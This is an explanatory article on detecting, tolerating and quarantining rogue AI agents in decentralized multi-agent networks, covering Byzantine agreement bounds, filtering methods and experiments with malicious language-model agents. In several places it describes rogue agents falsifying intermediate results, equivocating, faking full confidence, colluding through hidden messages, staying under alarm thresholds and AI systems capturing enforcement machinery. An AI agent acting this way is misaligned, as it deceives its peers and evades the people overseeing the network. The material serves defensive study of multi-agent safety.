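# Isolating a rogue agent in a decentralized network

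## What a rogue agent, a decentralized network and a quarantine are

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that plans a task, acts on it through software tools, observes the outcome and repeats the cycle. Organisations already use agents to write code, answer customers and process documents, and the agents of different organisations are beginning to deal with one another directly. These agents form a decentralized network if no single party controls all of them, sees all of their messages or can remove any of them at will. A rogue agent is a member that breaks the network's rules or acts against its interests. To quarantine it, some or all of the other members stop exchanging messages, work or money with it. Inside one company's computer system, an administrator can arrange this alone. A decentralized network has no such administrator, and the question is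 whether the remaining agents and their operators can quarantine a rogue agent together.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) describes a financial report that takes four agents to produce because none has all the skills. Suppose four firms each own one of the agents and pass the work down a line. Agent A takes the client's request and plans the report, B collects the company filings, C extracts revenue and profit from them, and D computes the trend and sends the finished report to the client. If C passes on a revenue of $120 million when the filing shows $90 million, the report will be wrong even though D calculates correctly.

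B's owner holds the filing but never sees C's figure. D's owner sees the figure and whatever version of the earlier work C chose to pass on. The client sees only the end product. Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026), in *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, study this kind of arrangement, in which each agent decides which part of a task to do and which agent should get the rest. They call what C did intermediate falsification, and they also list subtler attacks. C could falsify the record of completed work, or instruct a harmless agent to return the wrong answer so that suspicion falls on that agent. C's owner need not be dishonest. An attacker may have hidden an instruction in a document that C read, or the model may have misread a table.

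### The vocabulary of faults

"Rogue" covers bad design, takeover by an attacker, plain error and goals that diverge from those of the people the agent serves. Researchers treat a network as a set of nodes (its members, whether agents, computers or people) and the connections between them (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*). Computer scientists call the worst kind of misbehaviour a Byzantine fault, in which a node may do anything, including behave well for months and then tell different lies to different peers. Making such contradictory statements is called equivocation, as when an agent gives a peer one revenue figure and an auditor another. If f of a network's n nodes are Byzantine, then under the assumptions of a classic theorem, n must be at least 3f + 1 for the honest nodes to agree.

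This kind of counting assumes that the nodes are independent. In a Sybil attack, one party runs many nodes and passes them off as independent. In collusion, several rogue nodes coordinate or cover for one another. Correlated failure can happen without coordination. For example, if three agents run the same model, all three may misread a table in the same way.

Tolerance is a network's ability to survive a rogue node without finding it. If D asks three agents for the revenue and takes the majority answer, one liar does no harm. Detection is noticing that something is wrong, and attribution is establishing which node did it. If two agents answer 90 and one answers 120, D detects a problem at once, but it can attribute the problem to the agent that answered 120 only by assuming that the majority is right.

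Recall, precision and false-positive rate measure how good a detector is. If 10 of 100 agents are rogue and a detector accuses 12 agents, 9 of them rogue, its recall is 90 per cent (9 of the 10 rogues), its precision is 75 per cent (9 of the 12 accused) and its false-positive rate is 3.3 per cent (3 of the 90 honest agents). In a network of 1,000 agents with a single rogue, the same detector will probably catch the rogue but will also accuse about 33 honest agents, so its precision falls below 3 per cent. If the network cuts off every agent the detector accuses, nearly all of the agents it cuts off will be honest.

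### Three meanings of "decentralized"

"Decentralized" can refer to ownership of the nodes, access to the messages or the power to remove a node. A system can spread one of these among many parties while concentrating another in a few.

Ownership is the easiest to observe. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, sorts deployments by the minimum governance that all their agents share. One organisation may run every agent, or several organisations may accept common rules, as sellers on a marketplace do. Agents may also encounter unfamiliar agents on public infrastructure with no common authority, where each owner governs only its own agents.

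Who owns the agents in a network doesn't determine who can see what they do. Independent firms can let their agents coordinate through a shared memory, which computer scientists call a blackboard, where agents post tasks and other agents claim them and write back the results. Whoever runs the blackboard is in a position to read everything on it, even though the agents have many owners. A company with ten thousand agents of its own may see less, even if it stores every message, because the agents act faster than its staff can review.

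The power to remove a node can also belong to someone other than its owner. On a marketplace, the sellers own the agents, but the operator can suspend any of them. In the agent economy that Tomašev and colleagues propose, agents trade directly with one another, but each must have a cryptographic identifier listed in a central directory and tied to a verified legal owner. The market can remove an agent by revoking its identifier. Without a directory or an operator, each owner decides only whether their own agent will deal with another. D's owner can stop accepting work from C while B's owner continues to deal with it. A quarantine ends an agent's dealings with others but doesn't stop the program, so C keeps running on its owner's machine, which nobody else can switch off.

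### From suspicion to readmission

Defence against a rogue agent starts when somebody notices it, which takes evidence such as a second extraction of the same figure or an odd pattern of traffic. That evidence may be too scattered to be useful. Reid and colleagues describe malicious instructions that travel through several organisations, each of which sees only a small local oddity, such as one unexpected call to an outside service. A capable rogue agent can also keep its activity just under a known alarm threshold, so Tomašev and colleagues want monitors to vary their triggers and hide them from the participants.

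Attribution requires records that can be combined and identities that do not change. Each of the four firms logs its own agent on its own servers, and when nobody can join the logs, Reid and colleagues call this a broken attribution chain. They propose a shared identity system and records that each participant signs cryptographically, with a mark that only the signer can produce and anyone can check. C's owner can then no longer deny that the figure of 120 million came from C. The signature does not show that the figure is true, so somebody still has to compare it with the filing.

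Peers can act before a verdict. D can have another agent repeat the extraction, refuse large commitments that depend on C, or warn its neighbours. These steps are counteraction, which covers every measure short of cutting the node off. They require speed more than authority, since every owner may decide how its own agent behaves. A market operator, where one exists, can also act. Tomašev and colleagues suggest raising a suspect's transaction costs or capping its requests before anyone resorts to a general halt.

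Quarantine also requires that the suspect cannot shed its identity, or it will return under a new name. Reid and colleagues make the same point about reputation scores. Tomašev and colleagues would also link agents created by other agents to a legal owner, which would keep C from continuing through a copy. Somebody must have the authority to exclude C, or enough of its neighbours must choose to. They must act quickly, because agents make commitments at machine speed, and an organisation that has sent data or money across its boundary must rely on goodwill, contracts or courts to get it back. If C has already handed parts of its work to agents elsewhere, those subtasks must be stopped too.

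A quarantined agent needs a way to rejoin the network, because the accusation may be wrong, or an attacker may have taken over an agent that can be repaired. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes procedures for safe resumption when an inquiry finds that the interruption was unwarranted. Readmitting an agent that did go rogue is harder than restarting it. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes how a single malicious document can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and change its behaviour weeks later, in an unrelated session. Whoever readmits C would want to inspect that memory, but it belongs to C's owner.

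### Does decentralization make the network safer?

Supporters of decentralization argue first that it leaves no centre to attack. Laws and colleagues, who study the weaknesses of these systems, grant that working without a coordinator means "eliminating single points of failure". A central defence, such as an emergency switch that can isolate any agent, would also be a target. Tomašev and colleagues warn that if powerful people, or the AI systems themselves, captured a market's central enforcement machinery, they could disable it or turn it into a weapon.

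Decentralized networks are also attractive because agents can check one another. Hammond and colleagues suggest that such networks could help to detect security threats and keep a local breach from spreading, and that groups of agents might be built to be "more robust than their single-agent counterparts". *TRUST* (2026), a design for a decentralized auditing service, requires an agent to get approval from a network of auditors before a sensitive operation. An anomaly during the work triggers human intervention or a reversal of the action. The value of extra checkers depends on how different they are. If each of three checkers misses one falsification in ten, and they err independently, all three miss one in a thousand, but three copies of one model that fail on the same inputs still miss one in ten.

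Damage may also stay local. C can falsify its own figure, but it cannot read B's files or spend D's money if each firm has kept its permissions narrow. Tomašev and colleagues take this argument furthest. They claim that a multi-agent system may be "a more governable substrate" because overseers can regulate visible transactions between agents more easily than the hidden reasoning of one very powerful system. This claim gives only limited support to decentralization, because it compares many agents with one agent, and the market they rely on for the advantage has a central directory, circuit breakers and overseers with the right to intervene. They also concede that the scheme needs some centralized enforcement.

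The opponents base their case on the lack of anyone who can see the whole network. In the systems that Laws and colleagues examine, "no single entity has complete visibility into task execution", and no one can compel the agents to behave. Reid and colleagues list the "absence of convening authority" among the risks of open environments: no central party has the authority to issue identities or enforce a shutdown across deployments, and protections cover only those who volunteer for them. Even Tomašev and colleagues write that in large agent networks "centralised oversight may not be possible", because responsibility is spread among many parties.

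*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) concludes that policy belongs at a centre. Its models are SANE and Ethane, two designs for computer networks in which one logical controller decides which machine may reach which service and the switches only carry out its decisions. The paper argues that an agent that outsiders can manipulate cannot reliably block its own leaks, because "the enforcer and the constrained party are the ...". This is a convincing argument against leaving C to police itself, but it does not rule out having D police C. However, the paper adds that a policy works only if all traffic passes through the point of enforcement, and D cannot meet that condition as long as C can deal with someone else instead.

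The connections that let agents help one another can also spread harm. Chu describes a single compromised agent spreading malicious intent through the trust between peers until the whole network is compromised. Hammond and colleagues add that a few developers supply the models behind most agents, so apparently independent nodes may share the same weaknesses. They also note that agents may collude through messages with hidden content. According to Reid and colleagues, deployers on the open internet cannot verify how many of their counterparties run on the same model. Deployers who rely on a diversity of models therefore cannot check that it exists.

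Much of this disagreement comes from looking at different steps of a defence. The arguments in favour are mostly about surviving a rogue node, while those against are mostly about finding and removing it. Both sides could be right about the same network if it kept producing correct reports despite C but never managed to expel it.

### Nine cases

The Byzantine generals problem concerns tolerance alone, meaning how many liars a group can withstand without having to identify them. Experiments on groups of language-model agents test whether the agents outvote a malicious member or adopt its answer. Other experiments test detectors that pick a suspect and cut its connections. In these, the number of honest agents cut off matters as much as the number of rogues caught. Work on signed records and an automated auditor tests whether attribution is possible when nobody watched the whole task.

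Two older networks have excluded members in a system where members have different owners. Ethereum, a blockchain, takes deposits from the operators who validate its transactions and expels validators that provably break certain rules, so it is a test of quarantine enforced by a protocol. On Mastodon, a social network of independently run servers, each administrator decided whether to block the servers of Gab, another social network. That case tests what a quarantine achieves when nobody can order it and some members decline to join.

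When messages copy themselves from agent to agent, the main issue is how long a network has before a quarantine comes too late. Microsoft's test network of more than 100 agents helps check whether problems seen in small laboratory groups also arise in a live system. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the attacking agents all belonged to OpenAI. OpenAI had every right to switch them off, so the attack tests whether a single owner notices in time that it should.

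## The Byzantine generals problem: agreeing while some nodes lie

A group that decides by majority vote can survive a few liars if all its honest members count the same votes. A liar can prevent this by telling different members different things. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) worked out how many honest members a group needs to ensure that they still count the same votes. They were concerned with computer systems that have to keep working when a component fails, such as the redundant processors of a missile defence system, but they framed the problem as a story about an army.

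Several generals of the Byzantine army have camped around an enemy city and can communicate only by messenger. They must attack or retreat together, so each general observes the enemy and sends the others his opinion. Some of them are traitors. If all the loyal generals receive the same list of opinions and follow the majority, they will act alike. A few traitors can then tip the result only when the loyal generals are almost evenly split, and in that case neither plan is bad. Getting the same list to everyone is hard because a traitor can send "attack" to one general and "retreat" to another.

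Lamport and his co-authors therefore study one sender at a time. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, and a solution must meet two conditions:

1. All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
2. If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sent.

Each general takes a turn as commander to pass on his own opinion. In a network of agents, the commander is whichever node reports a value, such as agent C with its revenue figure, and the lieutenants are the nodes that have to use that value.

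### Why three nodes cannot cope with one liar

A commander has two lieutenants, and one of the three is a traitor. Messages arrive unaltered, and the receiver knows who sent them and notices if one is missing. A sender can put anything into a message, including a false report of what somebody else told him.

Suppose first that the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack. Lieutenant 2 is the traitor, and he tells Lieutenant 1 that the commander said "retreat". Lieutenant 1 now has an order to attack and a report from Lieutenant 2 that the order was to retreat. Because the commander is loyal, Lieutenant 1 must attack under the second condition.

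Suppose instead that the commander is the traitor. He orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 2 is loyal this time and truthfully reports that the commander said "retreat". Lieutenant 1 has received the same two messages as before, so he cannot tell the two situations apart and must attack in both. He therefore has to follow the commander's direct order whatever Lieutenant 2 reports.

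By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat whenever the commander tells him to. So if a treacherous commander orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat, each does as he is told. The two loyal lieutenants have then obeyed different orders, which breaks the first condition. More rounds of messages do not help if the traitor keeps his lies consistent.

Lamport and colleagues advise readers to be very suspicious of informal arguments like this one, because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. They cite *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) for the rigorous version.

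Approximate agreement is also impossible for three generals. Suppose the lieutenants only have to attack within ten minutes of each other, and within ten minutes of the time a loyal commander sets. If three generals could manage that, they could also reach exact agreement, which is impossible. The commander could send 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat". A lieutenant who settled on a time of 1:10 or earlier would attack, and one who settled on 1:50 or later would retreat. A lieutenant with a time in between would copy his colleague's decision, or retreat if the colleague had not reached one either.

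### Four nodes, and the general bound

One more honest node is enough to reach agreement. C sends its revenue figure to A, B and D. Each of the three then sends the value it received to the other two, and each takes the majority of the three values it holds.

If C is honest and sends 90 to everyone, but B is rogue and passes on 120, then D holds 90 from C, 90 from A and 120 from B. D settles on the majority value, 90, and A does the same. If C is the rogue and sends 90 to A and D but 120 to B, all three receivers are honest and pass on what they got. Each then holds 90, 90 and 120 and settles on 90. If C sends three different figures, there is no majority, and all three receivers use a default value they fixed in advance.

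In the first two cases D has the same evidence: 90 from C, 90 from A and 120 from B. It cannot tell whether B or C lied, but its decision is correct either way.

The same proportion holds for larger groups. Suppose some method let six generals withstand two traitors. Three generals could then use it by each playing the part of two of the six. A single traitor among the three would control only two of the six parts, so the two loyal generals would still reach agreement. Since three generals cannot do this, no method for six exists. The same argument rules out every group of 3f or fewer nodes with f traitors, so a network of n nodes needs n ≥ 3f + 1. It takes four nodes to withstand one rogue, seven for two and 100 for 33.

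The bound is also sufficient when every node can reach every other directly. For larger f, the receivers repeat the exchange in layers. Each receiver passes on the value it received by acting as commander in a smaller version of the procedure, designed to withstand one fewer traitor. The number of messages grows quickly. With ten nodes and three rogues, the last layer alone can take 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 3,024 messages. Dolev and Strong, in *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement*, found methods that need far fewer messages in large networks, but they also proved that no method can guarantee agreement in fewer than f + 1 rounds.

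The bound describes the worst case, in which the rogues lie as cleverly as possible. Some groups may do better than the bound when the rogues are less skilled. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that groups of seven language-model agents often did so even with six "malicious" members, though these were weaker models rather than strategic liars.

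### Enough independent routes

So far, every node could send messages directly to every other. In most networks, some messages have to pass through intermediaries, and a rogue intermediary can alter them. *The Byzantine generals strike again* (Dolev, 1982) proved that agreement then also requires the network's connectivity to be at least 2f + 1. Connectivity is the smallest number of nodes whose removal splits the network into parts that cannot reach each other.

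*Unanimity in an Unknown and Unreliable Environment* (Dolev, 1981) uses a ring of four nodes to show what goes wrong below that number. Nodes x and y sit at opposite corners, so they can communicate only through u and w. If u or w is rogue, it can filter messages so that x and y always get different versions. Even if x and y knew that the rogue was either u or w, they could not tell which version was right.

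With connectivity of 2f + 1, any two nodes have at least 2f + 1 routes between them that share no intermediary. A sender can send a copy of its message along each route. Each rogue sits on at most one route, so the f rogues can spoil at most f copies, and at least f + 1 arrive intact. The receiver accepts any value that arrives in f + 1 matching copies, since the rogues cannot produce that many false ones.

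The four firms that pass a financial report down a line have enough agents to withstand one rogue, but too few links between them. Removing B or C cuts the line in two, so its connectivity is 1, whereas withstanding one rogue requires 3. Four nodes reach a connectivity of 3 only if each communicates directly with all the others.

*Exact Byzantine Consensus in Directed Graphs* (Tseng and Vaidya, 2012) describes the two conditions as jointly necessary and sufficient for networks whose links are two-way and whose nodes work in step. If some links are one-way, at least 3f + 1 nodes are still needed, but the connectivity condition is no longer necessary.

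### What signatures change

The three-node argument depended on a lieutenant being able to misreport the commander's order. A lieutenant can no longer do this if each general signs his messages and nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter what he signed.

Suppose the treacherous commander now sends Lieutenant 1 a signed order to attack and Lieutenant 2 a signed order to retreat. Each lieutenant forwards the order he received to the other, so both have both orders. They apply the same fixed rule for conflicting orders and act alike. They also know the commander is the traitor, because only he could have signed both orders. With signatures, the protocol therefore provides attribution and evidence that a third party can check.

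With signatures, the loyal generals can agree on what a sender said no matter how many traitors there are. Signatures also reduce the links the network needs to the minimum, which is enough for the loyal generals to reach one another without going through a traitor.

Signatures ensure that all honest nodes hold the same list of votes, but rogues can still decide a majority vote if they cast most of the votes. Signatures also expose equivocation, but they don't reveal that a figure is false if C signs the same one for everyone. A network that uses signatures must also guard against replay, in which a rogue resends an old signed message as if it were new, so Lamport and colleagues recommend numbering the messages in sequence.

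### Averaging without the extremes

The methods above require nodes to have a lot of information about the network, such as its membership or the routes that messages take. A node in a large open network may have information only about its neighbours. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) studies what nodes can achieve with only this local information when they try to agree on a number, such as a sensor reading.

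Ordinarily, each node repeatedly averages its own value with those of its neighbours until all the values agree. This method fails if even one node never changes its value, because that node can pull all the others to whatever value it holds.

W-MSR, short for Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced, adds a filter to the averaging. F is the largest number of rogue neighbours that a node has to reckon with. In every round, each honest node goes through three steps:

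1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. It discards the F largest of the values above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than F, and does the same with the F smallest of the values below its own.
3. It averages what is left with its own value, and the result is its new value.

Suppose a node has the value 5, its neighbours report 4, 5, 6 and 100, and F = 1. The node drops 100, the larger of the two values above its own, and 4, the only value below. It then averages the remaining 5 and 6 with its own 5 and gets 16/3, or about 5.33. Averaging all five values would have given 24.

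The 4 that the node discarded was probably an honest report. The node can't tell, but the filter works anyway. If the rogue neighbour had reported 5.9 instead of 100, the node would have discarded the honest 6 and kept the false 5.9, for a result of 5.3. This would do little harm, because 5.9 is between two honest values, 5 and 6. In general, a rogue value above the node's own survives only if the node discards F larger values, at least one of which came from an honest neighbour. The honest nodes' values therefore never leave the range in which they started.

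LeBlanc and colleagues simulated a network of 14 nodes in which the best-connected node was rogue. Under plain averaging, the rogue node drove the others' values out of their starting range and kept them from agreeing. Under W-MSR, the honest nodes agreed on a value inside that range, but the rogue node could still determine which value by starting there and never changing. For example, if honest agents' estimates of a company's revenue range from 80 to 100 million dollars, a rogue agent may be able to bring them all to 80 million by repeatedly reporting that figure. The method therefore gives more protection when the honest nodes' starting values are closer together.

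Staying in range doesn't guarantee that the nodes will agree. LeBlanc and his co-authors construct a network of eight nodes in two groups of four, in which each node has links to the three others in its group and to two nodes in the other group. If one group starts at 10 and the other at 20, with F = 2, every node receives exactly two values that differ from its own, discards both and keeps its current value. The two groups therefore never agree, even if all eight nodes are honest. Yet this network passes both of the classical tests for two rogues, since it has more than the required seven nodes and has the required connectivity of 5.

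It lacks the property that LeBlanc and colleagues call robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two groups of nodes with no member in common, at least one group contains a node with r or more neighbours outside that group. This means that two separate groups can never both be closed to outside influence. A robustness of 2F + 1 is enough for W-MSR to bring the honest nodes to agreement, because some node in one of the groups then has at least 2F + 1 outside neighbours. It may discard F of their values, and F more may come from rogues, which still leaves one honest outside value to move it. The limit F applies to each honest node's neighbourhood, so a large network can contain many more than F rogues if they are spread thinly.

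Robustness is hard to verify. According to the paper, no efficient test for it was known, and a network of 14 nodes has about 2.4 million pairs of groups to check. Building robustness in from the start is easier. An r-robust network stays r-robust if every new node links to at least r existing nodes, and nodes can enforce this rule without a map of the network.

The same analysis shows how equivocation, or sending different values to different neighbours, raises the number of nodes needed. If all nodes are directly linked and rogues can equivocate, W-MSR works exactly when n ≥ 3F + 1, the same bound as in the Byzantine generals problem. If every rogue has to send the same value to everyone, n ≥ 2F + 1 is enough, which means a simple majority of nodes must be honest. A shared blackboard would impose this restriction, as long as its operator shows every reader the same values.

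### What the guarantees leave out

None of these methods needs to identify the lying node, and most of them cannot. Dolev gives the example of a node that receives one message from node z while all the other nodes claim to have received a different one. This doesn't prove that z is faulty, because z and the receiving node may be the only reliable nodes in the system. The receiving node can safely conclude that z is faulty only if it assumes a limit on the number of faulty nodes, and even then many faulty nodes remain indistinguishable from reliable ones. W-MSR discards the extreme values in each round without identifying the faulty nodes. A rogue node can therefore remain in the network permanently, and the other nodes have to keep using the extra messages and spare nodes that keep the rogue harmless.

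The guarantee also depends on the assumption that there are at most f rogues, but in an open network nobody can count them beforehand. Ten nodes can withstand three rogues, so a Sybil attack that supplies four of the ten breaks the guarantee. Such an attack is easy unless false identities cost money, as they do in Ethereum. A correlated failure of four agents also breaks the guarantee, even without an attacker.

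Honest nodes must behave predictably. Lamport and colleagues explain that voting works because all working processors produce the same output from the same input. Honest nodes must also answer within a known time, since other nodes can detect a missing message only by timing out, and a node that replies late counts as faulty. Two honest language-model agents may summarise the same document in different words and take very different amounts of time. A majority vote needs a way to decide which summaries match, and W-MSR needs a way to order answers so that some count as more extreme than others.

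In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) use a score in place of the missing order. Each agent uses its own model to rate its neighbours' answers from 0 to 1, then discards up to F of those it rates below its own. This extends the filter to written answers but loses the old guarantee, because the filter is now only as good as the agent's judgement. They point out that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores, discard them and stay wrong.

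Finally, honest agents can agree on a value that is false. The second of Lamport's conditions protects a value only if its sender is honest. A rogue sender can start from a false figure and, in the words of a course text from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, "otherwise follow the algorithm to the letter". If C alone has read the filing and reports 120 to everyone, even a flawless protocol will make all the honest agents agree on 120. Lamport and his co-authors advise using several separate sources for any important input, as a missile defence system uses several radars. For the financial report, other agents would extract the revenue from the filing independently, and the protocol can then ensure that everyone works from the same set of readings.

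## Groups of language-model agents with a malicious member

Honest agents that all hold the same set of readings still have to choose one. Language-model agents can judge the content of a message, so they might choose better than the processors Lamport considered, but they might also choose worse, because honest agents make mistakes and a confident liar may persuade them to abandon a correct answer. Since 2025, researchers have tested this by placing rogue members in small groups of agents that exchange answers.

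### Six "malicious" agents out of seven

In the result that seems most at odds with the theory, Zheng and colleagues found that groups of seven agents often reached the right answer with six "malicious" members. They used ten arithmetic problems from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. One is to find the price of twelve concert tickets at $40 each, with 5 per cent off every ticket beyond the tenth. Each agent solved the problem alone, then exchanged answers with its neighbours and could revise its own. The group's joint answer was right on nine of the ten problems when all seven agents could communicate directly, and on seven of the ten when they were arranged in a chain, where an agent receives messages only from the agents next to it.

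The honest agent ran GPT-4o-mini and the other six ran GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and weaker model. All seven had the same prompt, which told them to be helpful and solve the problem step by step, so the six "malicious" agents were not instructed to lie. In the fully connected group, 44 of the 70 initial answers were correct. The honest agent gave only ten of the 70, so the "malicious" agents must have got at least 34 of their 60 answers right. The experiment therefore shows how a group copes with weak members, which is much easier than coping with liars.

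The same models did worse at the start on XSTest, which tests whether a model refuses harmless requests because they sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty. Only 19 of the 70 initial answers in the fully connected group were acceptable, but 52 were acceptable after the exchange, so good answers did spread from a minority. The shape of the network mattered a lot. The fully connected group was right on eight of ten questions, and the chain was right on two. A star, where all messages pass through one central agent, was right on nine questions with the honest agent at the centre and on one with a "malicious" agent there.

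Zheng and colleagues picked the questions by hand to separate strong models from weak ones. Each task had only ten questions, so one question moves the score by ten percentage points. The expected verdict for every XSTest question was "safe", so the test can't show whether a group would adopt "safe" just as readily when the request was dangerous.

### Why the one-third bound still stands

The bound n ≥ 3f + 1, under which seven nodes can withstand at most two rogues, applies to agreement on a value that only the sender knows at first. Success with six rogues among seven agents does not refute it if the agents are solving an arithmetic problem. A lieutenant cannot work out the commander's order for himself, but an agent can work out the answer to the problem, even if it ignores every message it receives. If six neighbours claim that the concert tickets cost $500, an honest agent can multiply,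 subtract the discount and keep its own answer of $476.

The bound also describes what honest nodes can guarantee no matter what the rogue nodes do. Getting nine out of ten answers right against weak but well-meaning models does not establish such a guarantee. If six of seven nodes really are rogue, the theorem's requirement that honest nodes agree is met trivially, because there is only one honest node. Zheng and colleagues instead measured whether the whole group, including its "malicious" members, produced the right answer.

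The four firms' financial report contains both kinds of task. D can check a growth rate by recalculating it from the revenue figures, but it needs the filing to check C's claim that revenue was $120 million. Even with the filing, D would have to repeat C's work, and the firms divided the work among their agents to avoid that. If the filing is confidential, D may not be able to get it.

### Confidence that a rogue can fake

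Zheng and colleagues also propose CP-WBFT, a method that gives more weight to confident agents. Each answer comes with a confidence value between 0 and 1. An agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour's confidence is higher than its own, and the group then selects the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence.

In one version, the agent states its confidence. In another, a small classifier estimates it from the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. Zheng and colleagues trained this classifier on examples of right and wrong answers, then tested it with one honest agent running LLaMA 3.1 and six "malicious" agents running the older LLaMA 3, both small open models. On average, only one agent in seven started with the right answer, but the group chose correctly on all ten problems in every network shape. The version with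 stated confidence did much worse on XSTest, where groups got two to four questions out of ten right.

In a network with many owners, each owner would supply the confidence value for its own agent, and a rogue could always report 1.0. Lee and colleagues tested this attack on groups of seven, made up of four honest agents running a strong model, two running a weaker one, and one rogue. The rogue sent an old answer to a different question and claimed full confidence. On 100 competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of strong agents running GPT-4o-mini fell from 81 to 50 per cent in a fully connected group. On 30 common-sense questions, the accuracy of strong agents running GPT-5 fell from 85 to 17 per cent. Accuracy fell this far even though one rogue in seven is well within the classical limit for deliberate rogues.

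Self-Anchored Consensus is a version of the W-MSR filter in which each agent scores its neighbours' answers itself and ignores what senders claim about their own reliability. Each agent first answers alone. In each round, it solves the problem again for comparison before scoring the answers it receives. After filtering, it reads the remaining answers with their scores and writes a new answer, or keeps its old one if it still believes it is correct. The agents repeat this for a fixed number of rounds. With seven agents and six rounds, the method takes 91 calls to a language model, compared with seven if each agent answers only once.

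Against the same rogue, the strong agents' accuracy fell only from 81 to 78 per cent on the mathematics problems and from 83 to 82 per cent on the common-sense questions. Lee and colleagues also ran a harder test with three rogues and four honest agents that used GPT-5.6 Sol, a much more capable model. Working alone, the honest agents solved every problem in a set from a mathematics competition. After six rounds of exchange, they solved 93 per cent under Self-Anchored Consensus and 10 per cent under CP-WBFT. The filter prevented a collapse, but the agents did better without the exchange.

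In a fully connected group of small open models, again with one rogue, the weak honest agents improved more than the strong ones. Their accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems rose from 42 to 55 per cent, while that of the strong agents rose from 68 to 72 per cent. Self-Anchored Consensus can therefore be worth its overhead when honest agents differ in ability or make different mistakes.

Self-Anchored Consensus has a weaker mathematical guarantee than W-MSR, but it needs a network robustness of only F + 1 rather than 2F + 1. Seven fully connected nodes have a robustness of 4, which allows for three rogues under the new condition and one under W-MSR's. Meeting the F + 1 condition ensures that each agent has at least one answer left after filtering, that information from some agent can still reach all the others, and that no surviving answer scores lower than the lowest-scoring answer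 from a reliable agent.

An answer that passes the filter may still come from a rogue agent, and the guarantee doesn't cover whether the agents end up with the correct answer. The rogue answers in the experiments were also easy to detect because they answered a different problem, which an agent that can solve the original will usually notice. A long derivation with one subtle error would be a harder test.

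### A separate panel of evaluators

Some multi-agent systems appoint a leader that proposes an answer for the others to vote on. A rogue leader can waste a round, and several in succession can hold up the group for a long time. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, remove the leader and divide the agents into workers, which answer questions, and evaluators, which judge the answers. Their protocol has three phases:

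1. The user sends a question to all workers. Each answers without consulting the others and sends its answer to all evaluators through a broadcast protocol that prevents equivocation.
2. Each evaluator gives every answer five scores from 0 to 20. These cover contradictions of known facts, invented facts, failure to follow the instructions, departures from the context and faulty logic.
3. The evaluators exchange their scores and combine them with a geometric median. They choose the answer with the highest combined score, and each sends it to the user.

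Each evaluator's five scores form a point in five-dimensional space, and the geometric median is the location with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' points. A few extreme points move it much less than they would an average. The protocol assumes that most workers and most evaluators are honest and that messages arrive within a known time.

Jo and Park used up to nine small open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families as workers. Their eight evaluators were mostly much stronger models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. On 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, the system got 71 right. Jo and Park estimated that leader-based systems would have got 64 right if they required a two-thirds vote, or 50 with a simple majority. They based these estimates on an assumption about how good the leader's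 proposal would be, so the comparison is rough.

One test of resistance to rogues used a single question and included a rogue worker that inserted advertisements into its answer and changed numbers. Rogue evaluators then joined the eight honest ones, one at a time, and each gave the rogue worker full marks and the honest workers zero. The system still chose a correct answer with six rogue evaluators, but with seven it chose the rogue worker's answer, even though a majority of the evaluators (eight of 15) were honest.

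The ordinary median, which is easier to work out by hand, shows why the margin is so thin. The honest evaluators gave the best answer total scores between 66 and 100, and the rogue's answer between 0 and 39. With seven zeros added, the best answer's median drops to the lowest honest score, 66. With seven scores of 100 added, the median for the rogue's answer rises to the highest honest score, 39. The ordinary median would have picked the better answer, although the geometric median did not. But when nearly half the evaluators are rogue, the outcome depends on the honest evaluator that makes the worst mistake. If a single honest evaluator had given the rogue's answer 70, the rogue would have won under the ordinary median too.

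Honest evaluators did make mistakes. In the same example, a wrong answer from an honest worker received a combined score of 83.0, higher than two correct answers, which scored 80.4 and 55.6. The rogue's answer scored only 28.5, probably because the advertisements made it easy to spot. A rogue that submitted a plausible wrong answer would have a much better chance of scoring well.

Jo and Park's paper assumes an honest majority, builds on existing methods for broadcasting and combining scores, and supports its design with experiments. It contains no theorem or proof that language-model agents require new methods of verification, although Chu's survey says that Jo and Park "prove" this. The survey also says that classical guarantees don't carry over to these agents because their output is partly random.

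The survey's broader claim is only partly right. Ordinary software around the model can run a classical protocol, which still guarantees that every honest agent receives the same list of answers, no matter how randomly the models wrote them. However, a vote on that list still needs enough honest answers that match and are correct.

### Agreement without a right answer

In some joint decisions, agents only need to agree with each other, as when they pick a meeting time and any time will do. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) turns this kind of decision into a game. Each agent starts with a random number from 0 to 50. In every round, it sends all the others a number and a reason for it, and then votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two-thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The honest agents succeed if they all hold the same number at the end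 and one of them started with it.

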